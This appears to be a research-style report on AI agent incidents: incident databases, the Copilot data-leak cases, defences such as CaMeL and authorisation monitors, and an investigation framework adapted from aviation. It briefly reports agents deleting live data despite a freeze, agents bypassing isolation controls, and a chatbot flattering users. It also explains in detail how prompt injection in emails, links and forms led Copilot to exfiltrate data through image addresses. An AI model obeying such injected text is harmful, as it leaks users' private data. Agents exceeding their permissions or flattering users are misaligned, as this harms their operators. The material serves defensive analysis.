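The registry also assigns codes from OWASP's list of agent risks. The 451 records within the list's scope have an average of 2.14 codes each, and fixed rules alone supplied the codes for 175 of them. Kumar and colleagues recommend using the codes to find cases and warn against using them to rank risks. However, the Agent Incident Registry website suggests that a claim such as "goal hijack accounts for most in-the-wild agent incidents" can be "a query, not an opinion". Such a query would count overlapping labels,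 and according to the same website, the collection depends on who publishes.

Kumar and colleagues also have a disclosed conflict of interest because their employer sells agent security products. Such a vendor benefits if agents appear to need protection, and the curators decided which records to include and how to label them. They published a source and a quotation for each record, so outsiders can check those decisions. They also planned a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet running when they froze the data in September 2026.

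### Failures between people and agents

Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy from existing databases. They took 2,249 records from AIAAIC, a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation, and 1,505 from the AI Incident Database, for a total of 3,754. They searched these records for 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". The search produced 979 records, including 29 duplicates.

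They then read the source reports for the remaining 950 and excluded 255. Of these, 135 did not concern an agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that did not arise between an agent and the people around it. That left 695 incidents. EchoLeak would probably be excluded for lack of actual harm.

Their definition of an agent is broad enough to include Amazon's Alexa and Tesla's Autopilot. In 453 of the incidents, the system had low autonomy, meaning the user was involved in each action. In the other 242, the system took the lead. Only the systems in this second group closely resemble coding agents that work through a task by themselves.

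The taxonomy has 12 types of failure in three stages, and an incident can have several types:

| Stage | Type of failure | Incidents | With high autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| During interaction | Unclear agent role | 88 | 25 |
| | Unclear provenance of information | 224 | 40 |
| | Limited visibility | 38 | 19 |
| | Insufficient control | 81 | 36 |
| | Boundary violation | 261 | 91 |
| When wrong | Failure goes undetected | 152 | 38 |
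| | No timely intervention | 60 | 54 |
| | Intervention or handoff failure | 42 | 17 |
| | No effective repair | 42 | 20 |
| Over time | Accumulated behavioural drift | 56 | 13 |
| | Overextension of delegated authority | 44 | 28 |
| | Unhealthy dependency | 54 | 5 |

("Boundary violation" here means that an agent did more than its user understood they had delegated, which is narrower than the failure of a trust boundary.)

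Two researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents, and their agreement on each type had a kappa between 0.74 and 0.93. This is much better evidence that other people could repeat the coding than the registry offers.

The types can separate incidents that a harm-based scheme would treat as identical, such as three data deletions that Wang and colleagues use as examples. The Replit deletion illustrates insufficient control, because the user had no way to enforce the freeze. The PocketOS deletion illustrates a lack of timely intervention, because it took only nine seconds. The third illustrates a lack of effective repair, because Google's Antigravity agent wiped a drive partition with a command that bypassed the recycle bin.

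Each label suggests a different fix: a limit the agent cannot override, a pause before deletion, or a way for users to reverse deletions. All three are fairly durable because they work regardless of why the agent decided to delete something. A company that gives an agent access to live data would benefit from having all three.

Wang and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that lowering autonomy changes how a system fails rather than whether it fails, since all 12 types occur at both levels of autonomy. A collection that contains only failures can't establish this, because low-autonomy systems might fail far less often per task and still produce every type eventually. The researchers acknowledge that their high-autonomy incidents come mostly from later years, and that they developed the types from a collection of mostly low-autonomy incidents.

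### What never reaches a database

Neither catalogue includes every incident in the public record. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed roughly 230 incidents, or about a quarter of those eligible. All 23 fitted the existing types, so the omissions probably affect the counts more than the categories.

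The databases also differ from each other. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database. Only six appeared in both, or 20% of the 30 distinct incidents. The subset is tiny, and the true overlap may be higher because each database has its own titles, so the same system might be called an "agent" in one and an "assistant" in the other.

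The overlap between the two databases gives an estimate of 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53 incidents in total, including those that both missed. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The method assumes that the two databases find incidents independently, but both depend on the news. Well-known incidents tend to reach both, which makes the estimate too low.

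*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that an event must pass to appear in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was responsible, make a record that survives, and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its scope. Even if 70% of incidents passed each filter, only about 12% would pass all six.

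Some incidents are much more likely to be reported than others. A chatbot's shocking reply to an English-speaking customer can spread within hours, while a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages certain postcodes may never make the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) raises the same problem for harms to children that build up gradually, such as dependence on a chatbot, which rarely produce a single event to report. Among agent incidents, a researcher who finds a flaw in Copilot has good reason to publish it, but a company can quietly restore a database that its own agent deleted.

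The contents of the AI Incident Database also depend on the habits of a few contributors. According to Mengesha and colleagues, 123 named people supplied 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most of those who described their methods submitted articles they happened to read. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) concludes that the database does not straightforwardly represent the underlying incidents, since only a very small fraction of incidents reported in the media reach it.

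Selection also distorts trends, and not always in the same direction. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public interest in AI increases the number of reports, while familiarity makes each new incident less newsworthy. Mengesha and colleagues found a misleading trend when they searched the OECD's monitor for US cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The search returned 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but after they removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

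They then estimated the underlying rate, mainly from figures published by OpenAI. Conversations in which users sought help with such thoughts rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. The share that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, while matches in the monitor rose almost tenfold. The estimate is rough because it applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, but counting incident reports could not have shown the improvement.

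### Designing a better record

Wang and colleagues list facts that neither AIAAIC nor the AI Incident Database records: how autonomous the agent was, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether there was a checkpoint, whether anyone could undo the outcome, and who was harmed. Most of these would help someone choose a repair. Each needs its own field, because a single label such as "serious agent failure" would mix the size of the loss with the absence of a checkpoint.

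Extra fields will often stay empty as long as the evidence comes from press reports and advisories, so records also need an explicit "unknown" value. If the registry assumed there were no safeguards whenever none were mentioned, 80% of its records would appear to involve an unprotected agent, which the evidence doesn't support.

People who build a database also have to state what they count and let others count differently. An insurer might want one record per victim, and an engineer one per vulnerability. Kumar and colleagues keep a list showing which record each of the 602 candidates went into and why, so someone who disagrees with a merger can reverse it and recalculate the totals.

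## Repeated data leaks from Microsoft's Copilot agents

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for several products. Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their company's emails and files, Copilot Personal is a consumer assistant, and Copilot Studio lets companies build their own agents. From January 2025 to August 2026, outside researchers reported data leaks in all three, and Microsoft patched them. A database that sorted these leaks by harm would repeatedly record the same one, confidential data at risk. Tracing each leak from where the attacker's text entered to where the data left shows which leaks happened in similar ways and which fixes might have stopped several at once.

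### EchoLeak, crossing by crossing

EchoLeak began with an email from outside the company, containing instructions for Copilot disguised as ordinary business text. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Copilot a question. Copilot then searched the employee's mail and files and added what it found to the model's prompt, a design called retrieval-augmented generation. If the results included the attacker's email, the prompt contained its instructions along with internal documents, and the model could follow those instructions. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click on the email.

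Copilot's answer then included an image whose web address contained private data. The program displaying the answer tried to load the image, and that request delivered the data to the attacker's server. The case study *EchoLeak* describes the safeguards along the way:

| Crossing | Safeguard | Why the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside email enters Copilot's context | A classifier looked for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient |
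| Private data enters the answer | Copilot could open only what the user could open | The user was allowed to see the data |
| An outside address enters the answer | A filter removed links | The filter missed one way of writing them |
| The image request leaves | The browser loaded images only from approved domains | An approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request |

The leak needed all four crossings, so blocking any one of them would have stopped it. But the classifier and the link filter relied on recognising a particular form of text, and an attacker can usually find another form. The list of approved domains did not depend on wording, but it failed because it checked only where a request went first, not where the data ended up.

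Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Aim Security contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. According to *EchoLeak*, Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external communications out of Copilot's context in some situations.

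Stripping one type of link is close to a payload-specific patch. Keeping outside mail out of the context blocks the leak at its start, whatever the mail contains, but an employee who asks Copilot about a supplier's contract may then get an answer that ignores the supplier's emails.

### Reprompt

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes an attack on Copilot Personal that began with one click on a link. The link led to Copilot's genuine website but could contain an attacker's prompt, which Copilot ran with the user's authority, as if the user had typed it.

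Copilot then requested pages from the attacker's server, with personal details in the URLs. These could include the user's location or a summary of the last conversation. Each reply could supply the next instruction, so inspecting the original link would not reveal what the attacker eventually took. Copilot's safeguard against putting sensitive data in such requests covered only the first request.

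The Next Web dates the report to Microsoft to August 2025 and the patch to January 2026. Varonis confirms the patch without describing it.

The official records leave some doubt about which product was at fault. Pustozerova and colleagues list Reprompt as CVE-2026-24307, but Microsoft's entry under that number, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Varonis states that Reprompt did not affect customers of that product. Either the CVE number belongs to a different flaw or one of these sources names the wrong product, so counts of leaks by product based on these records could easily be wrong.

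### ShareLeak and an earlier leak in Copilot Studio

ShareLeak (CVE-2026-21520) was a vulnerability in Copilot Studio. Capsule Security found that an outsider could write instructions into a form that an agent would later read. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) reports that these instructions could override the agent's intended task and make it send data to a server the attacker controlled. Capsule found a similar weakness in Salesforce's Agentforce, so the problem is not limited to Microsoft. Microsoft patched ShareLeak, but it is unclear what it changed.

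More is known about the repair of an earlier leak in the same product. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, Sharbat (2025) built a simplified copy of a customer service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made with Copilot Studio. The agent read incoming email, looked up customer details and forwarded each request to the right employee. Sharbat emailed it instructions and, with no human involved at the company's end, it replied with the contents of an internal file and then with customer records from a connected Salesforce account.

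Sharbat's employer, Zenity, reported this in February 2025, and Microsoft issued a fix in April. In Zenity's tests, the original emails no longer worked, mainly because a classifier now caught them. Sharbat argues that emails with other phrasings, tones or languages could still get through. Zenity has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security for AI agents, but EchoLeak got past a similar classifier, which supports his argument.

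A different fix, restricting the agent's emails to the company's own addresses, would have stopped it from emailing data to outsiders, however the attacker phrased the message. This probably wouldn't have interfered with the agent's work, because its job was to forward requests to employees and it never needed to email anyone outside the company.

### Two later leaks

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (June 2026) described a leak from the search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attacker's prompt arrived in a link, as in Reprompt, and the data left in the address of an image, as in EchoLeak. Microsoft neutralised images in Copilot's answers only once an answer was complete, but the browser began loading them while the text was still appearing. As in EchoLeak, the list of approved domains failed because of an approved service, this time Bing, whose image search would fetch an outside address.

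The CoSnitch attack on Copilot Personal again needed one click on a link. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) shows Copilot reading a connected Gmail account and sending out what it found through its ordinary ability to open web pages. In a related attack, a web page that a user asked Copilot to summarise could plant instructions in Copilot's long-term memory, where they stayed until the user deleted them. Varonis reported the flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them in August 2026. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions about* notes that nobody outside Microsoft knows how it patched them.

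| Leak | What entered | How data left | Known repair | First boundary to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharbat's test (Copilot Studio) | Email | Email | Mainly a classifier, by Zenity's tests | System–environment |
| EchoLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot) | Email | Image address, through Teams | Some links and images stripped; option to exclude outside mail | System–environment |
| Reprompt (Copilot Personal) | Prompt in a link | Copilot's own web requests | Patched, details unknown | User–agent |
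| ShareLeak (Copilot Studio) | Text in a form | Transfer to an attacker's server | Patched, details unknown | System–environment |
| SearchLeak (Microsoft 365 Copilot's search) | Prompt in a link | Image address, through Bing | Patched, details unknown | User–agent |
| CoSnitch (Copilot Personal) | Prompt in a link | Copilot's own web requests | Patched, details unknown | User–agent |

The last column distinguishes between outsiders' content, which Copilot should have treated as information, and text that arrived as the user's own request. Pustozerova and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms, classifying EchoLeak and ShareLeak under the agent's data and Reprompt under its context.

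### Whether a repeat means a failed patch

The leaks involved different products and features, so a second leak at the same boundary does not prove that an earlier patch failed. Proof would require data to leak by the same path through the same feature after the repair, and none of the six leaks is clearly such a case.

Reprompt and CoSnitch are the most similar pair, because they share a product, a way in and a way to send data out. Varonis reported CoSnitch a month before Microsoft patched Reprompt, so CoSnitch did not bypass the finished patch, but a very similar path stayed open for seven months after that patch. SearchLeak and EchoLeak both used Microsoft 365 Copilot, but the EchoLeak fix may still block the route through Teams. In Copilot Studio, customers choose each agent's data and tools, so Microsoft cannot close every path by itself.

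The repeats are better evidence that the repairs were narrow. After EchoLeak, Microsoft could have checked every approved domain for services that fetch outside addresses, and would probably have found Bing. Varonis now recommends this check. It is easier to think of in hindsight, and Microsoft has a great many services to check, but the idea follows directly from recording how the data left instead of recording only "prompt injection".

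### Filters and attackers who adapt

A company that classifies these leaks by harm might limit which files Copilot can read, while one that classifies them by cause tends to add checks on the input. Microsoft's entry for ShareLeak, *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), files it under "command injection", a category from ordinary software in which an attacker inserts special characters into a command. Programmers can neutralise those characters because the list of them is fixed. *EchoLeak* points out that natural language has no fixed structure to check.

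Developers instead use a classifier to estimate whether a text is an attack. They can also train the model to ignore instructions in material it retrieves. Both defences respond to the payload and work only if the classifier or the model recognises it as hostile.

Defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection do much worse once attackers can adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, including filters and specially trained models. They adjusted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The developers of most of these defences had reported near-zero success rates for attackers, largely because they had tested against fixed attacks. Newer defences may do better, but a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks is still weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who keeps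 trying.

Even a very good filter has trouble with persistence. Suppose a filter stops 99% of malicious emails and an attacker sends 100 different ones. If each has an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

An attacker who learns from each failure would succeed more often than that. Letting through 1% is an excellent result for a spam filter, but when an assistant can read a whole mailbox, one successful attack may be enough to leak private data.

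Some defences sound structural but still depend on recognition. *EchoLeak* recommends "strict prompt partitioning", one version of which puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. The tags give the model useful information, but nothing forces it to comply, so this version belongs with trained resistance.

### Removing one of three ingredients

Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the leak, but some are much harder to remove than others.

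For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the route by which data leaves is usually the ingredient of a leak that can be removed with the least loss of usefulness. An office assistant loses most of its purpose if it cannot read the company's files, and a good part of it if it ignores outside mail. It becomes only slightly less convenient if its answers never load images from outside addresses.

It is difficult to find every path by which data can leave the system. The Copilot leaks used images, web requests and email, and Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* (2026) adds a preview of HTML content. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that if an agent drafts replies to customers, requiring approval before it sends them does not stop it from disclosing data through another permitted path. The rule of three ingredients therefore works best as a requirement on the whole system, which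 engineers have to check again whenever they add a feature.

Sometimes data leaks through a feature that users want. Reprompt and CoSnitch both used Copilot Personal's ability to open web pages. Disabling that ability would stop both leaks, but it would also prevent much legitimate research.

### Separating control from data

A more ambitious approach keeps all three ingredients but prevents untrusted text from determining the agent's actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents the best-known example, a system called CaMeL.

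CaMeL uses two language models. Suppose a user asks it to summarise this week's project emails and send the summary to Priya. One model receives only this request and writes a short program to find the emails, have them summarised, look up Priya's address and send her the summary. The other model reads the emails and writes the summary, but cannot call tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of data came from. Before the summary is sent, the software can check whether Priya is allowed to see everything that went into it.

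A malicious email can still corrupt the summary, but it cannot add a step that sends the summary to a stranger, because the program was complete before either model read the email.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) generalises the idea into the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. The paper describes six patterns for achieving this. In the strictest, the model only picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. In "plan-then-execute", the agent decides its sequence of actions before it reads anything from outside. The looser patterns let the agent do more useful work but protect less against attacks. For instance, plan-then-execute does not stop a malicious document from changing the wording of an email that the agent had planned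 to send.

### What structural defences cost

CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while providing a security guarantee. An undefended system completed 84%. A seven-point drop is modest where a leak would be serious, but a system with that average could still fail every task of a particular kind. CaMeL has most trouble when the right next step depends on what a document says, because it has to write its program before reading the document.

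In *MASDRIFT*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the downsides of a related defence, checking each of an agent's actions against what the user authorised. They gave AI agents, working alone or in teams, 600 office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, the agents had to check payments to vendors and prepare a batch. They also had the tools to issue the payments, but were not allowed to do so until the user approved. There was no attacker. The danger was that the user's restriction would get lost as one agent passed work to another.

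Xu and colleagues had a separate agent read the user's request and write a rule for each tool. A monitor then gave every attempted tool call two scores:

- ρ is 0 if the call fits what the rule permits, 1 if that is uncertain and 2 if it does not fit.
- ζ is 0 if the request already authorises use of the tool, 1 if the user must approve first and 2 if the tool is off limits.

The call goes through if the higher score, max(ρ, ζ), is 0, requires the user's confirmation if it is 1, and is blocked if it is 2. Drafting the payment batch would score 0 on both. Issuing a payment would score at least 1, even with the right vendor and amount, because the user had not approved it yet.

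They compared two places to keep the rules. In "re-anchoring", the monitor checks every call against the original rules, which the working agents cannot alter. In "chain propagation", each agent hands a copy of the rules to the next and may make the rules stricter but never looser.

| | Re-anchoring | Chain propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions | Fewer in all six model configurations | None |
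| Required tool calls blocked, worst configuration | 3.5% | 54.5% |
| Change in task completion | 1.6 points lower overall, at most 4.5 in any configuration | Up to 36.3 points lower |

Chain propagation looks safer if one counts only unauthorised actions, but it did badly on task completion because agents could not foresee what later steps would require and made the rules too strict. The two figures people quote from this study, 1.6 and 36.3, are not quite comparable, because 1.6 is an overall result and 36.3 comes from the worst configuration. The gap is still wide when the worst configurations are compared, at 4.5 against 36.3.

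Re-anchoring could have greater drawbacks in practice than in the main experiments, where the system automatically approved every request for confirmation. A real user would take time to answer and might refuse. A tired user might approve everything, a weakness that Microsoft's red team has exploited in its own tests.

### Structural defences applied to the Copilot leaks

MASDRIFT did not test prompt injection. Re-anchoring alone would have missed several of the Copilot leaks. In EchoLeak and SearchLeak, the data left when a browser loaded an image, so Copilot made no tool call at that point for a monitor to check.

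Re-anchoring and CaMeL both treat the user's request as trustworthy, but in Reprompt and CoSnitch the attacker wrote the request. A monitor comparing Copilot's actions with that request would have found that they matched. Copilot therefore has to treat a prompt that arrives in a link as untrusted until the user has read it and chosen to run it. Varonis recommends treating links and pre-filled prompts as untrusted input for this reason.

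Sharbat's agent started work whenever an email arrived, so it had no user request. Its builder's instructions would have to serve as the anchor instead, and would need to be specific enough to rule out emailing strangers.

So the advice to "use a structural defence" is too general to be a repair, because an engineer has to know which text the defence trusts and which exits it covers. A record of the path provides this information.

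### The case for layered filters

Some useful work cannot be separated in this way. If a user tells an assistant to "do whatever Dana asks for in her email", the email is supposed to direct the assistant. A support agent has to read a stranger's message, look up an account and reply, which takes all three ingredients, so forbidding the combination would rule out the agent altogether.

Filters are a reasonable choice, and several together are better than one. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. EchoLeak shows why that figure is too low, since the researchers studied each safeguard and found a way around it, though they had to find four gaps instead of one. Many attackers will have less skill or patience and will reuse published attacks, which filters catch well. A company can also update a filter quickly while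 its engineers work on a slower redesign.

RockCyber's *Agent Authorization Boundaries in Incident Response* (2026) cites a much larger benefit from structural limits. In one test, attackers succeeded 74.6% of the time when the policy on tool calls was permissive and never when it was restrictive. The paper doesn't name the study. It also doesn't report how much legitimate work the restrictive policy stopped, which matters because a policy that blocked every call would also reduce attackers' success rate to zero.

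A company can often keep the agent and limit the worst thing it can do. The support agent could be allowed to open only the account of the customer who wrote in, and to reply only to the address on file for that account. OpenAI's guide takes the same approach to a coding agent, which may propose a change but not merge it into the main code. An agent limited this way might still waste time or propose something harmful. Filters can reduce how often that happens, but they are a poor choice as the only protection where a single miss would expose every customer's records.

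## A human-factors framework and the records it needs

Investigators can stop too early, at "pilot error" after an aviation accident or at "the model ignored its instructions" after an agent incident. *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) cites estimates that human error contributes to 70% to 80% of aviation accidents, and argues that stopping at "pilot error" is like telling patients they are "sick" without looking for the illness. The system, HFACS, gives investigators a structured way to find out what led to the error. Ezell and colleagues drew on methods of this kind for AI agents and listed the records an investigator would need.

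### Four levels of failure

In 1972 an airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades while its crew tried to fix what turned out to be a burnt-out indicator light. The altitude hold had disconnected, and nobody was watching the altitude. An HFACS coder would start with the act closest to the crash and work upwards:

| Level | What it covers | Question about the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | Errors and violations by the crew | What did the crew fail to notice or do? |
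| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, illness, poor coordination | Had they agreed who would fly while the others looked at the light? |
| Unsafe supervision | Poor training, risky schedules, known problems left alone | Had their supervisors trained them to divide the work? |
| Organisational influences | Budgets, culture, procedures | Had the airline cut training to save money? |

The levels come from the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when holes in several layers line up. Reason did not define the holes, so Shappell and Wiegmann used more than 300 naval aviation accidents to categorize them.

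The framework's distinction between "exceptional" and "routine" violations is especially useful for choosing a repair. An exceptional violation is out of character for the pilot, such as flying under a bridge. A routine violation is a habit that supervisors tolerate, such as regularly flying in weather for which the pilot has no authorisation. When coders find a routine violation, they have to look for the supervisor who failed to enforce the rule, because disciplining one pilot would leave everyone else's habit in place.

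*Development of effective human factors interventions for aviation safety management* describes HFIX, a companion matrix to HFACS. For each HFACS category they have found, analysts consider five kinds of repair, aimed at the organisation, the crew, the technology, the task and the environment. For the Everglades crash, they would have to consider a louder altitude alarm as well as more training.

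### How consistently coders apply HFACS

In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 trained coders sort 95 causes taken from real accident reports. Agreement averaged 85% on the level and 69% on the category within it. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, was 0.79 for levels and 0.67 for categories. Researchers usually want about 0.8 and treat 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions, so both results are borderline.

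When 59 of the coders repeated the exercise, they chose the same category as before 78% of the time. The two categories that distinguish a slip from a bad choice, "skill-based error" and "decision error", were among the five least reliable.

The task was also easier than a real investigation because the coders did not have to find the causes. They received five ready-made causes for each of the 19 categories, according to a journal article on the same study (Ergai, Cohen and colleagues, 2016).

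O'Connor (2008) set a harder task, using the U.S. Department of Defense's version of HFACS. Each of 123 naval aviators training as safety officers read about one of two real accidents and chose causes from 147 detailed "nanocodes" that the department had added to the scheme. The aviators mostly agreed on which codes to reject, but they did not reach acceptable agreement on any code that at least half of them chose. Two experts selected 21 codes for one of the accidents, and the aviators matched them significantly more often than chance on only six.

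A high overall score can therefore be misleading. If 140 of the 147 codes obviously don't apply, two coders who agree on those and nothing else still agree on 95% of the codes.

The published evidence on this problem is disputed. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Two of the three reviewers had created HFACS. Burnham (2017), writing from the US Air Force's safety centre, replied that only six of the papers specifically examined agreement between coders, and that five of those found the scheme unreliable. Shappell blamed the poor reliability on the nanocodes, which are not part of the original HFACS.

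Ergai's results partly support Shappell, since coders agreed more on the broad levels. But Burnham counted two of the three direct tests of the original scheme as unfavourable. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* also found low agreement on categories, both among military air traffic controllers and among human-factors specialists. Coders tend to agree least on the details that an engineer needs most. An agent framework would do better to use its categories as questions to be answered from records.

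### From pilots to agents

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an agent incident into three groups:

| Group | Factors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | A change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok made it bring up a political topic in unrelated conversations |
| Contextual factors | Task definition, tools, information | A shop's software limits requests, so a support agent cannot see a customer's orders and gives generic advice |
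| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action execution | A coding agent overlooks an existing part of a program and builds a duplicate |

(A system prompt is the developer's standing instructions to the model. Learning methods are the techniques that adjust a model during training, such as rewarding answers that people prefer.)

The four cognitive errors follow the order in which an agent works. A coding agent adding payments to a website might overlook existing code (observation), fail to grasp that a subscription bills the customer repeatedly (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action execution).

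Cognitive errors are closest to the harm, but they arise from system and contextual factors. System factors are the most promising targets for a durable fix, because they stay the same from one use to the next and can cause whole classes of incidents. They can also be the hardest to confirm as causes. After an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users, even OpenAI could say only that several changes, each apparently beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

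Each factor is a hypothesis, and Ezell and colleagues link it to records that could test it:

| Suspected factor | Records that could test it |
|---|---|
| Training data, feedback or learning methods | Training documentation and the change log for that model version |
| System prompt | The exact prompt in use at the time |
| Scaffolding | The inputs and outputs of each scaffolding component |
| Task definition | The user's request |
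| Tools | Versions, permissions, errors and the tool's state before and after |
| Information | The web pages, documents and tool results that the model received |
| Cognitive error | The model's written reasoning, responses and actions |

### One purchase, three hypotheses

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a WF-20 water filter. The agent compares prices on several websites, one of which contains hidden text telling shopping assistants that the WF-90 has replaced the WF-20. The user receives a WF-90, which doesn't fit.

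The hostile page is an obvious suspect, but there are at least three explanations:

| Hypothesis | Type of factor | What the log would show |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden text changed the agent's choice | Contextual (information) | The model chose the WF-20 before the page loaded and ordered the WF-90 afterwards |
| The agent had already confused the two filters | Cognitive (understanding) | The model chose the WF-90 before the page loaded |
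| The scaffolding ordered the wrong item | System (scaffolding) | The model wrote an order for the WF-20, but the shop received one for the WF-90 |

An investigator should start with the purchase command the model wrote. If the command names the WF-20, the scaffolding is at fault and the hostile page is probably a coincidence. If it names the WF-90, the investigator can distinguish between the other two hypotheses by checking the model's last choice before the page loaded.

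Timing alone doesn't prove that the hidden text caused the switch, since the page might also have advertised a discount on the WF-90. The investigator could rerun the task 20 times with the original page and 20 times with the hidden text removed. If the agent bought the WF-90 in 15 of the runs with the hidden text and one of the runs without it, the text would be the likely cause. The reruns must use the same model version and settings as the original run, which is why Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to include them.

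Whichever of the three explanations is correct, ordinary software could compare the item in the final order with the model number the user typed, and stop the purchase if they differ. The investigation would still matter, because hidden text that can change an order might also cause the agent to give away the user's address, which this check would not catch.

### The three incidents

Ezell and colleagues coded EchoLeak themselves from public information. The other two codings below use their categories and are hypotheses:

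| Incident | Possible factors | Records that would test them |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Scaffolding that missed hostile input and harmful output; a malicious email; failure to tell its commands from the user's, or a decision to obey them | Copilot's full input, reasoning and filter logs |
| Replit deletion | More tool access than the task needed; the wrong priority given to the freeze | The agent's database permissions, and whether the freeze instruction was still in its input |
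| Hugging Face break-in | Training that rewarded finding answers by any route; weak isolation controls; a decision to go around them | Training change logs, the agents' reasoning and network records |

These codings leave out the upper half of HFACS. The published list of factors covers development choices such as feedback data and prompts, but has no category for supervision, budgets or deadlines. A coder could record that Replit's agent had too much access, but not why somebody approved that access.

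To help fill this gap, Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of the organisational context as well as the technical one. These include design changes after release, documented safeguards, registers of the risks a company has assumed, and the routes for approving or escalating a decision.

### Records to report and records to keep

Some of the best evidence is too sensitive to send out with every report. A full log of the filter purchase, for example, might contain the user's address and card details. Ezell and colleagues therefore separate what a company should report by default from what it should keep in case investigators ask:

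| Type of record | Include in the report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and scaffolding, with times and anonymised user and session identifiers |
| System information | Public documentation, exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings | Training methods, evaluation results, safeguards, change logs |
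| Tools | Name, version, possible actions, access requirements | Attempted actions, data returned, source of the credentials, errors, the tool's state before and after |

For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model and scaffolding so that they can reconstruct what happened.

A company has to start keeping these records before anything goes wrong. As act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the European Commission wants continuous documentation because the signs of a coming incident are often scattered and easily overwritten. Some developers agree with business customers to store no inputs or outputs by default. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may make a full investigation impossible, and suggest limiting who can get such an agreement.

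### What an attack adds to the list

Pustozerova and colleagues say the Ezell framework mainly suits incidents without an attacker. Their September 2026 paper draws on input from 23 experts and proposes a preliminary list of records for attacks on agents. It adds three main kinds of evidence.

Investigators need a record of the agent's **memory reads and writes**. If the false claim about the WF-90 had reached the shopping agent through a saved note, the investigator could use the record of every write to trace the claim back to the hostile page.

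**Delegation.** An agent may act for a person or for another agent, using that person's permissions or its own. The investigator needs the whole chain of delegation back to whoever started the task, and the identity behind each tool call. Without these, a request made with a stolen credential could look the same as an authorised one.

**Messages between agents.** Each agent can work as intended while the combination fails. A research agent might accurately report that a website recommends the WF-90, and a purchasing agent might take the report as an instruction to buy it. The cause would be visible only in the message between them.

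Pustozerova and colleagues also want separate records of what an agent could do and what it did. If an agent used three of its 40 tools, the record of those three helps explain the incident, while the full list shows how much worse it could have been and which permissions the company could remove.

### Risks from the records themselves

Detailed logs can create privacy problems. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend deciding separately what to log and what to disclose, with different levels of detail for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce an incident and for courts. They suggest that standard reports use broad categories instead of narrative text, so that no entry identifies a company or person. This protects privacy but would remove most of what an engineer could learn from the purchase log, so investigators need access to the more detailed version.

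Attackers can exploit the reporting system too. A compromised agent might falsify its logs, or an attacker who knows which fields a report contains might design an attack that those fields don't capture. An attacker could cause an incident at a rival company to force it to disclose confidential information.

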